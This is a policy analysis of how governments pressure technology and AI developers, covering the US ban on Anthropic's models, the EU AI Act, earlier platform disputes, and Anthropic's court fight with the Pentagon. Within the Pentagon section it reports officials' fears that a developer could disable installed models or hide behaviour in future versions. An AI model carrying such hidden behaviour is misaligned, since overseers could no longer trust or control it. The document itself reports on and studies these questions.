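| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check that it is keeping to the accord |

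The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. It also gives the government no access to any model, because each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. Its terms are much less demanding than what Anthropic had already promised in June.

The Federal Trade Commission's involvement could make the accord stronger than it looks, because the commission has long treated a company's broken public promise as possible deception. If a company announced that it had an independent auditor and the auditor turned out not to be independent, the commission might have a case, even though no law required the company to hire an auditor.

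### European powers over general-purpose models

The European Union has put its demands into law through the AI Act of 2024. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models under the Act and has been able to enforce the rules for them since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, which may be well before launch. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

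Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, whereas China's regulator requires them to complete a filing first. The Commission's powers work mainly through investigation. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model, with access that may include the source code. It can then require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

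Developers can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic argued in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. On 16 October, Politico published the company's proposal for such a process, a confidential bill it had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators of models would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not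 precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

In the Fable 5 case in June, the government acted first, and Anthropic had to persuade officials to relent while its models were offline. Under the bill, officials would have needed to persuade a judge before the shutdown. If their evidence was as thin as Anthropic describes, they would probably have lost.

Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, and its standard of proof can fairly be criticized. An imminent catastrophe is hard to prove, particularly when nobody outside the company has used the model. A judge would also have to quickly weigh classified evidence about hacking. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its models hard to block. The bill would protect developers only if it also stopped the government from using export controls to block models.

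### Which steps were voluntary

The government has called almost everything except the June ban voluntary, but the situations it describes this way are very different. One way to distinguish them is by what a company could have expected if it had refused.

The 2024 testing agreements were voluntary in the ordinary sense. There is no public evidence that the government threatened OpenAI or Anthropic into signing, or punished companies that had not signed. The developers also benefited, because government specialists know things about weapons and hacking that companies don't. A company can also point to the government's tests when customers or lawmakers worry.

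The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an order, and the new classifier was one of the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic's four commitments fall between compelled and voluntary, because the company was already doing some of what it promised.

OpenAI's limited release was voluntary in name only. OpenAI might have staged the release anyway, since it had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic's shutdown, and Anthropic had restricted an earlier model in April on its own initiative. But OpenAI is much less likely to have chosen to have officials comment on its customers. Altman told his staff that he didn't want this as a long-term arrangement, and he agreed to it while his main competitor's best public model was offline on government orders.

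The accord is the most voluntary of the American steps taken after June, mainly because it requires so little of the companies. The August framework is harder to judge. The June order lets any developer stay out, but those that do have no assurance that they won't receive a letter like the one Anthropic received. Taking part may not protect them either, since government testers had examined Fable 5 before its launch.

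The EU's rules are compulsory, but in some ways a developer is safer under them. It can read the rules before it builds a model and challenge a decision in court, and if it loses, it may have to leave one market. In June, by contrast, Anthropic received a letter without details on a Friday evening and lost every market for its two newest models that night.

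## What happens when a company refuses

Anthropic had no chance to refuse the export controls on Fable 5, because the order took effect as soon as it arrived. A company that gets warning can withdraw the product, sue, or give up the government's business. Companies have tried all of these, and the government has usually still gotten part of what it wanted.

### Withdrawing a product

Google opened a censored search engine for mainland China, google.cn, in 2006. In January 2010 it announced that hackers in China had attacked its systems and targeted the email accounts of human rights activists, and that it would stop censoring results. That March, Google (2010) reported that Chinese officials had told the company self-censorship was "a non-negotiable legal requirement". Google then began sending google.cn's visitors to its uncensored site in Hong Kong.

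Officials wouldn't accept the automatic redirect either. At the end of June Google stopped it to keep its licence to operate in China, according to PBS's *Google Stops Redirect for Chinese Users* (2010). Google still gave mainland users a way to reach the Hong Kong site, but the Chinese government kept censoring some of the results they saw, Human Rights First's *Google and China* reported.

Google stopped censoring search results for the Chinese government, as it had wanted to, but users gained little because the state now filtered the results itself. Most people searching in China already used Baidu, a Chinese search engine that followed the censorship rules. Google's refusal left China without a company that had been willing to censor for it, but it also removed Baidu's strongest competitor.

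Canada did much worse when Meta refused its demand. The Online News Act of 2023 requires the largest platforms to pay news publishers for their content, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada instead. Google threatened something similar but eventually made a deal with publishers, according to GZERO Media's *Meta's news ban in Canada has led to a media disaster*.

Refusing cost Meta very little. It lost about 11 million Canadian dollars a year when the federal government stopped advertising on its platforms. Geist points out that the Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated Meta would have had to pay publishers at least 100 million. Many users didn't seem to notice that the news had gone. *When Journalism is Turned Off*, by Parker, Park and colleagues, found that six months later about a third of Canadians still said they used Facebook or Instagram to follow politics and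 current affairs.

The publishers suffered more. After a year, Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram and had not made up the loss on other platforms. According to KelownaNow's *Despite Carney's comments there's little hope Meta will lift its ban*, later research by the same group found that outlets such as CBC and CTV had largely recovered by moving to TikTok, but that small local outlets had been hurt disproportionately.

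Neither side has given in. When asked about repealing the act at a 2025 press conference, Prime Minister Mark Carney stressed the importance of spreading local news "as widely and as quickly as possible" (Policy Options, 2026). The question arose because Facebook's block had made it harder to get wildfire information to residents of British Columbia. In January 2026 the government said it had "no intention" of changing the law, despite American objections (Osman and Patriquin, 2026). But it was also in talks with Meta about restoring news (Global News, 2026).

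In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read iCloud data protected by Advanced Data Protection, The Record reports. This optional setting keeps the keys to a user's data on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read the data even if the police have a valid legal request. Apple refused, and stopped offering the setting in Britain that February. Its notice to customers repeated that it had never built "a backdoor or master key" and never would, and said that 15 categories of iCloud data would remain end-to-end encrypted by default.

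Without the setting, Apple holds the keys to the rest of a British customer's iCloud data, including backups and photos, and can hand over the contents in response to a lawful request. Apple built no back door, but Britain got much of what it wanted for people in Britain, though not the worldwide access that the first order reportedly demanded.

The American government took Apple's side. President Trump compared the order to something one might hear about in China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, called it an "egregious violation" of Americans' privacy, according to DIGIT. Britain dropped the order in August 2025, JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US* (2025) reported. It then issued a second order limited to customers in Britain, which Apple challenged in July 2026, according to CyberInsider's *Apple challenges new UK demand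 to access encrypted iCloud data*. The United States had less reason to object to the second order, because it affected few Americans. In October 2025, an Apple spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the company still couldn't offer the setting in Britain (*Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*).

China and Britain both objected to something a company offered, so the company's withdrawal gave them much of what they wanted. Canada wanted money, which it could not get from a company that left. The same distinction applies to demands on AI developers. A government that wants a chatbot to stop discussing a subject gets what it wants if the company withdraws the chatbot, but a government that wants to test models or receive reports about dangerous users needs the company to stay.

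### Where persuasion becomes coercion

Whether a lawsuit helps depends heavily on the country. X lost its case against India's Sahyog portal partly because the judge held that a foreign company couldn't claim the constitutional right to free speech. American companies have free speech rights at home, and the Supreme Court has used the First Amendment to limit informal government pressure as well as formal orders.

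The Court set the basic rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. It could not ban books, but it thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. It sent the lists to the police, and an officer visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the listed books. The distributor stopped selling them, and several publishers sued. The Court held that the commission's conduct was informal censorship and violated the Constitution.

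In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, sued Maria Vullo, a former financial regulator in New York. After a school shooting, Vullo had publicly encouraged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the group. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to go easy on an insurer's other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue, holding that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use their power to coerce others into punishing the group's speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

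An offer of leniency can therefore be coercive, which fits the earlier decision rule that a favour the state can withhold counts as part of the loss. The test would also help the companies that received the Missouri attorney general's letters about chatbots' rankings of presidents, because he had the power to investigate them and hinted that they might lose their legal immunity. But courts can apply the test only if somebody sues.

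In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two US states and several individuals claimed that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. A trial judge restricted officials' contacts with the platforms, and an appeals court largely agreed. The Supreme Court reversed without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue because they couldn't show that pressure from a particular official had led a platform to remove their posts, or probably would in the future. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating and had started before much of the pressure.

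Few users could meet that test. Chatbot users would find it even harder, because they may never know that the chatbot would once have answered differently.

The Missouri case ended in March 2026 with a settlement, the Missouri Attorney General's *Consent Decree*. For ten years it bars the Surgeon General's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from using threats or directives to get five platforms to suppress protected speech. It covers only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the official accounts of Missouri and Louisiana, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*. The agencies may still tell a platform that they think a post is wrong.

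The decree is a negotiated settlement with no finding or admission of a censorship campaign, as DiResta (2026) points out in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, although supporters have treated it as proof of one. The Trump administration also had little reason to defend its predecessor's conduct. It settled a similar case in May, and the Justice Department (2026) announced that unlawful coercion of social media companies "has no place in our country". The decree covers three agencies and five platforms, but neither the Justice Department nor Apple is among them, so it would not have prevented the department's demand that Apple remove ICEBlock.

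### Do AI answers have the same protection?

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described a platform's choices about which posts to show as editorial decisions, much like a newspaper's. It hasn't ruled on whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers in the same way.

The argument for protecting a model's answers as speech is that developers, like social platforms, make editorial decisions. They decide which subjects a model should treat cautiously, when it should give an opinion and what it should refuse, and some publish these rules. The argument against is that nobody at the company chooses or reads a particular answer before the user gets it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a company that leaves a judgement to an AI system has itself expressed anything.

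A developer's case is probably strongest when it is defending a rule it wrote and stands behind, such as a requirement that its model present both sides of abortion, because that rule is an editorial choice. Its case is much weaker when the government objects to a ranking that the model produced by chance and might not repeat.

The developer's own statements, such as public criticism of the government, are clearly protected, even if its model's answers aren't. Anthropic relied on that protection when it sued the Pentagon.

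### Anthropic's two conditions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's contracts allowed uses that Anthropic's ordinary terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits technically or see how the military used the model. The government vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a top secret clearance with the limits in place, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

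In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from federal agencies and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. He also suggested that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, since the designation implied that Claude was a danger to national security while use of the Act implied that it was essential.

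Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, in a post that called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". About an hour later Hegseth barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

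OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Hegseth had already told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. As the decision rule predicts, a willing rival made it easier for the state to carry out its threat. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, still filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

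A company that refuses a customer's terms can ordinarily expect to lose that customer. Anthropic was large enough to do without its two-year Pentagon award, worth up to $200 million. But Hegseth's post threatened its business with every defence contractor, and Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence.

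The government's lawyers later told the California court that the designation didn't stop defence contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Hegseth had told contractors the opposite in a post, and some had started looking for alternatives before the lawyers said this.

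### Should a supplier limit lawful use?

The government argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier shouldn't add its own rules. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed, at a December meeting, that the military call it for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the government's objection is serious, because an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company's answer.

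The Pentagon also doubted that it could rely on Anthropic. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael feared that the company might disable its software. At the appeals court hearing in May, the government's lawyer cited a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

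Amodei accepted that the government, not companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the limit on weapons on technical grounds, because he thought Claude couldn't yet be trusted to kill without human control. On surveillance, he argued that AI can now harm Americans' privacy in ways that lawmakers didn't anticipate when they wrote existing law. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

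The government's argument justifies buying from someone else, but not punishing the original supplier's other customers. Many suppliers sell on terms, and a customer who dislikes the terms can leave, as Amodei had offered to let the Pentagon do. Permitting "all lawful uses" also doesn't resolve Amodei's concern that the law allowed too much surveillance.

Fears of sabotage proved mostly unfounded. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it can't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, though no test can rule out every hidden behaviour.

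### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March, less than a month after Trump's post. The administration then withdrew the labels she had ruled on and allowed federal employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing because it thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than the military's freedom to choose its AI during a war.

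Their final rulings came a month apart:

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
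| Result | Judge Lin struck the designation down | Two judges of three upheld it |

Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a fair hearing. She cited *Vullo* in rejecting the argument that a contract dispute can't involve speech. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that she also ruled against Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she confirmed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and she didn't decide whether Claude's answers are speech.

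A Pentagon official said a week later that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The second designation was still in force, and the appeals court then upheld it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law doesn't require bad intent. On the point about installed models, the judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

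The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that it hadn't caused the designation. Hegseth's threat on 24 February supports the majority, because it depended on whether Anthropic accepted a contract term. But Michael, in his memorandum justifying the designation, complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin's explanation also fits the scale of the punishment better, since a ban on all business with military contractors goes far beyond anything a contract dispute required.

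Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deceptive and subversive acts, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that filed a brief for Anthropic, shares her concern. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes the law as a potentially coercive tool in federal purchasing.

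On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. If the ruling stands, p in the decision rule will be higher for every AI developer with federal customers, because officials will know that a court has approved this sanction.

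### What the refusals share

Each company refused one demand and tried to keep the rest of its business. Google kept its Chinese licence, Meta still runs Facebook in Canada, and Apple still sells iPhones in Britain. Anthropic was discussing its Mythos model with the White House within two months of Trump's ban. Limiting a refusal this way makes sense because it reduces what the company can lose. X could not limit its losses this way in Brazil, where refusing court orders meant losing the whole market, and it gave in within weeks.

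In each case, much of the harm fell on others who had no say in the refusal. Chinese users still got censored search results, small Canadian newspapers lost readers, British customers lost a privacy setting, and Anthropic's partners had to rebuild products. A government can blame the company for this harm, and a company can use it to pressure the government, as Meta did with news.

The American government's position also made a difference. It objected to Canada's and Britain's demands, and Britain withdrew its first order after American pressure. Anthropic's dispute was with its own government, so it had to rely on the courts. Lin's quick intervention probably saved Anthropic a great deal of money. This fits the prediction that companies refuse more often where courts can protect them, but doesn't confirm it, because Anthropic refused before it knew what any court would do.

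Four refusals can't show how often refusing works, especially since all four were public and involved large American companies that could absorb some losses. A government that quietly drops a demand after a company says no leaves almost no trace, so successful refusals may be much more common than they appear. Failed refusals may also be more common than they appear, since a company that refuses for a week and then gives in looks from outside like one that complied. Britain's order to Apple was secret, and the public learned of it only because someone told The Washington Post.

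Anthropic's dispute was the only one of the four about an AI model, and it was unusual because the demand concerned what a customer could do with the model rather than what the model told the public. The officials were also unusually hostile. A different defence secretary might have bought from OpenAI and left Anthropic's other customers alone.

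## How far the platform record predicts the treatment of AI developers

By the end of 2024, states had spent more than a decade learning how to get concessions from social platforms. Those methods carry over to AI developers only if the developers have the same vulnerabilities as the platforms, and often they don't.

| Factor | Social platforms | AI developers | Effect on state leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
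| Market size | Large audiences and advertising income in many countries | Many users abroad, but for some developers most of the revenue is at home | Weaker for host states, stronger for the home state |
| Local staff and assets | Sales and policy offices, cache servers | Few offices, some data centres, often rented | Weaker for most host states |
| Rivals ready to step in | Few close substitutes, because people go where their friends are | Several close substitutes, including models anyone can download | Stronger |
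| Ability to leave | Leaving gives up an audience built over years | Easy to leave a host state, nearly impossible to leave home | Weaker for host states, stronger for the home state |
| Legal protection | In the US, recognised editorial rights and immunity for users' posts | Unsettled on both counts | Stronger |
| Number of firms to press | A handful, receiving thousands of orders | A handful, each with a few major releases a year | Stronger |
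| The state's own need | Officials use platforms to reach the public | Armies, spy agencies and ministries want the product itself | Pushes both ways |

Market size is the easiest factor to measure. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, and less than 20% came from subscriptions, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's stock market filing. Yet Anthropic announced in 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of its chatbot, Claude, was abroad. Even if foreign subscribers paid in proportion to their use, they would have brought in less than 16% of revenue, spread over many countries. A host state that blocked Claude would anger many of its own people and cost Anthropic rather little. OpenAI probably has more to lose because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

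Business customers are a better target for governments. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google, which have data centres and other businesses in countries where Anthropic has almost nothing. A ministry there can put pressure on the partner instead of Anthropic.

The small number of developers matters mainly because it leaves governments with fewer decisions to make. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. A cabinet minister can personally follow every major release from five companies, as the US commerce secretary did with GPT-5.6, but nobody could personally follow the 97,006 removal requests that X received in half a year.

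### The home state's hold

Most of the platform record concerns host states pressing American companies, sometimes with the US government backing the companies. AI developers face a greater risk from their own government. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains why using the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's theory that a state at the hub of a global network can cut others off from it or watch what passes through it. Their examples were financial messaging and the internet. In AI, the hub is a few products and the cloud services that run them, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems.

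The US government can also affect a developer's supply of chips and electricity, its building permits, its federal contracts and its sales abroad. A company under pressure on one of these has to think about the others.

This helps to explain why a doubtful legal theory was enough to make Anthropic withdraw both models within hours in June 2026. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately by letter, without the usual public comment. But a foreigner who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights, and export controls had not traditionally covered such remote use, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law didn't cover it.

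When a government cuts off foreign access to AI models, it gives customers abroad a reason to find other suppliers. President Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States could deny others its GPS signal, and that possibility alone led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. CEPA reports that European and Asian customers have begun looking for other AI suppliers. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects some countries to accept inferior models in return for control. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, he contrasts this with Washington's goal of having its allies build on American technology.

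Each ban should make the next one less attractive to the government, but the official who orders a ban may worry much more about a cyberattack this month than about lost exports in five years.

### One model for every country

Platforms could satisfy most governments by geoblocking content. AI developers can do something similar for speech, by giving users in one country a different system prompt or classifier. Restricting a model in only one country doesn't work for dangerous abilities, because someone in Brazil can use a model to attack a bank in Germany. A state worried about hacking therefore wants the restriction everywhere. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had tighter safeguards in every country, although only one government had asked for them.

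This suggests that political demands will tend to produce national versions of a model, while security demands will produce global restrictions. The home state is again the exception on the political side, because its contract terms can shape the model that everyone uses.

### Models that nobody can recall

A state can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely given up by 2000. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls likewise can't stop frontier AI models from spreading, though the United States can still regulate AI at home.

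The argument depends on how capable the best downloadable models are. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In one test, models tried to break into a simulated company network through a 32-step attack. By Woodward and Rogoyski's account, the top American models averaged 28.5 steps and Kimi K3 averaged 17. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test, models had to write working attacks against a web browser component. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious result, which the best closed models reached on about 20 of 41 tasks. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less from them.

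That was still a significant lead for the closed models, and Moonshot has since released a newer version. As the gap narrows, a ban on an American model protects less and costs American companies more. The government will then probably focus on the period before release, when it can still keep a downloadable model from becoming public. China is in the same position with its own companies. Countries that adopted Chinese models in case Washington cut off American ones could lose access to future Chinese models if Beijing stopped allowing their release, though they would keep the versions they already had.

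### Agencies that want the model

Governments wanted platforms to remove content and hand over user information, but they rarely wanted the platforms' technology for themselves. By contrast, the US National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks by early June 2026, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*.

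This gives the agency a conflict of interest. Under the June executive order, its director decides which models are powerful enough to need early testing, and the agency may want to use those models. A delay that protects the public could also leave spies with an ability that defenders don't yet have. There's no public evidence that the agency has delayed a model for this reason, but the test criteria are classified, so outsiders would struggle to notice. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises a broader worry, that officials can use safety restrictions as political leverage over companies.

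The state's interest in a model gives its developer some bargaining power, because the developer can offer early access, technical help and special versions. But an agency that depends on a model has a strong reason to make sure that nobody, including the developer, can take it away.

### Scoring the predictions

The first four rows below show what someone who knew only the platform record up to 2024 should have expected for AI developers. The last row comes from the cases in which states threatened platforms' local employees.

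| Expectation | Result in 2025 and 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Officials start with informal pressure | Borne out | Canada's meeting with OpenAI, the Missouri letters, the Gemma letter, GPT-5.6 |
| Companies comply quickly under a block | Borne out, in few cases | The Grok blocks, the Fable 5 shutdown |
| One firm's concession spreads to others | Partly borne out | GPT-5.6 after Fable 5, the White House Accord |
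| Large markets get special versions | Partly borne out | National versions of ChatGPT |
| Threats to local staff produce the biggest concessions | Not borne out | The best-known AI disputes didn't turn on such threats |

Even the Fable 5 ban seems to have begun informally, since people on both sides say officials contacted Anthropic before using a legal power.

The evidence from blocks is more limited than it appears, because only the Fable 5 case clearly concerns an AI developer without a social platform. Grok's developer also runs a social platform, where Grok's pictures spread, so the Indonesian and Malaysian cases resemble the old platform disputes. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon doesn't count against the prediction, because the Pentagon threatened the company's contracts and its standing with other customers but didn't block Claude from the market.

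Whether concessions spread from one company to others is harder to judge. The Information describes limited releases as a "new normal" after the Anthropic dispute, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. Altman told his staff that complying was the best way to get GPT-5.6 to everyone as soon as possible. That would fit a reaction to a rival's loss of two models, but Axios reported that OpenAI's talks with officials had begun before the shutdown. In the Pentagon case, by contrast, OpenAI signed a contract within hours of Anthropic's refusal.

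AI developers have made special national versions of their products, but mostly not where a purely commercial theory would predict. The best-documented national versions of ChatGPT are for the UAE and Estonia, which are small markets, rather than for India, which such a theory would have put first. The UAE has money to invest, and Estonia had a school project that OpenAI wanted to try.

### What the platform record missed

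The largest gap in the platform record is the home state's willingness to act against its own leading companies. The United States pressed platforms informally before 2025, but the record has no close equivalent to a ban on foreign access that takes an American company's two newest and most powerful models off sale worldwide.

AI developers have also asked for more government involvement than platforms did. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for a binding federal framework, arguing that voluntary commitments and company policies aren't enough. Its central proposal is a mandatory government evaluation before release. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the evaluator couldn't block a model under this plan, and that a developer could release the model if the evaluation ran late. OpenAI would therefore accept a predictable delay but avoid a veto. Amodei went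 further in an essay days before the Fable 5 ban, arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Such rules can also burden smaller competitors, so the companies' motives are probably mixed.

Altman has floated giving American sovereign funds 5% of each leading AI company, according to a *Financial Times* story cited by Moon (2026). At Anthropic's reported valuation of over $900 billion, such a stake would be worth at least $45 billion. A government that owned it would lose money by harming the company, but not enough to deter it from doing so. If a shutdown cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.5 billion, which is small for a state that believes it is preventing a major cyberattack.

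Business partners have also become a channel for state pressure. Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents computers to it and sells its models, and Amazon researchers found the jailbreak that led to the ban. The Cairo Review predicts that cloud companies will become "quasi-regulators" of AI. Platforms faced a milder version of this problem with Apple's and Google's app stores, but neither store owned a large part of a social network while selling it computing power.

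### Demands that nobody records

All these scores rest on cases that became public, and both quiet concessions and quiet refusals go unrecorded.

The two gaps may not cancel out. If states make 100 demands and the public learns about 30, of which companies accepted 20, the visible compliance rate is 67%. With that same public record, the true rate would be 80% if companies quietly accepted 60 of the other 70 demands, and 30% if they quietly refused 60 of them.

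Informal deals can stay unclear even when they are public. A White House official denied that GPT-5.6 had needed any approval, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). By that description, the US government had nothing to record. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process, which leaves officials with emergency controls and closed-door pressure when a security concern arises.

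The platforms' transparency reports, despite their faults, helped show what governments had demanded. OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for user data, but these don't cover requests to change a model. Securities law may fill part of the gap as developers go public, since a company selling shares has to tell investors about serious risks. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes towards it could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A prospectus will reveal a ban, but it's unlikely to mention that a model's answer about a president was changed.

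The record probably overrepresents conflict because of the hidden cases. Developers have reason to hide concessions that would embarrass them, and officials who get what they want have no need to escalate. The bias should be worst for answers on political topics and mildest for bans, which customers notice at once.

### Needed too much to coerce?

A government that needs frontier AI doesn't necessarily need any particular developer. The Pentagon's experience counts against the argument that governments will hold back because customers can't easily switch, a difficulty the World Bank has described for governments in general. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June 2026, less than four months after breaking with Anthropic, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models and would no longer depend on a single supplier. The department had an obvious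 interest in claiming this, but it had several American suppliers to choose from.

A better reason to expect restraint is that coercion might ruin what the government wants. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, describes a hypothetical case. The government first forces a lab to hand over an existing model, which falls behind its competitors within months. It then asks for the newest model, finds refusals trained into the weights, and compels the lab to remove them. Some senior researchers leave, since they are rich and can easily get jobs at rival labs. Development slows, investors get nervous, and the lab struggles to pay for computers it has already ordered. The government bails it out in return for board seats and more procedures, and ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

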